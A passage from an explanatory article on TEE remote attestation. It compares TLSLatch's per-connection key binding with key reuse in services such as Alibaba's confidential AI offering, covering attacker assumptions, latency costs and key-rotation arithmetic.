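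Gu and colleagues are more optimistic that evidence can be linked to the current connection. In several older designs, the same long-lived key identifies the service and supports its attestation, so anyone who steals it can impersonate the protected service from an ordinary computer. TLSLatch instead attests a temporary key that belongs to one connection, so stealing the service's long-lived key is no longer enough to impersonate it.

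The two findings are compatible because they assume different attackers. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop someone who holds the service's credentials and also controls a TEE that the client would accept. In that case the client needs another reason to trust the machine, such as evidence of who operates it. Sakurai also proposes ownership certificates for this purpose.

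Stronger protection for each connection again requires a new report for every client. TLSLatch added 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds to a small request and limited the test server to about 270 requests per second. Alibaba's confidential AI service, which Gu and colleagues also tested, reuses a key after an initial exchange of 6 to 11 milliseconds. It answered small requests faster than TLSLatch, but an attacker who stole the key could use it until the service replaced it.

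The replacement interval limits how many clients someone with a stolen session key could mislead. If a million clients connect evenly over a day, a key that lasts an hour covers about 42,000 of them, and one that lasts a minute covers about 700. Replacing the key every minute would take only 42 seconds of signing per day, so a service that uses CPU quotes can use short-lived keys even if it can't generate a new quote for every client.

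A relayed connection does less damage when the attestation covers a fixed fact, such as a model's accuracy. The signed record remains valid whichever machine delivers it, because the verifier checks the record's contents, not the connection. Clients that send private data face the greatest danger, because replacing keys or updating the client's software can't make data private again once an attacker has read it.
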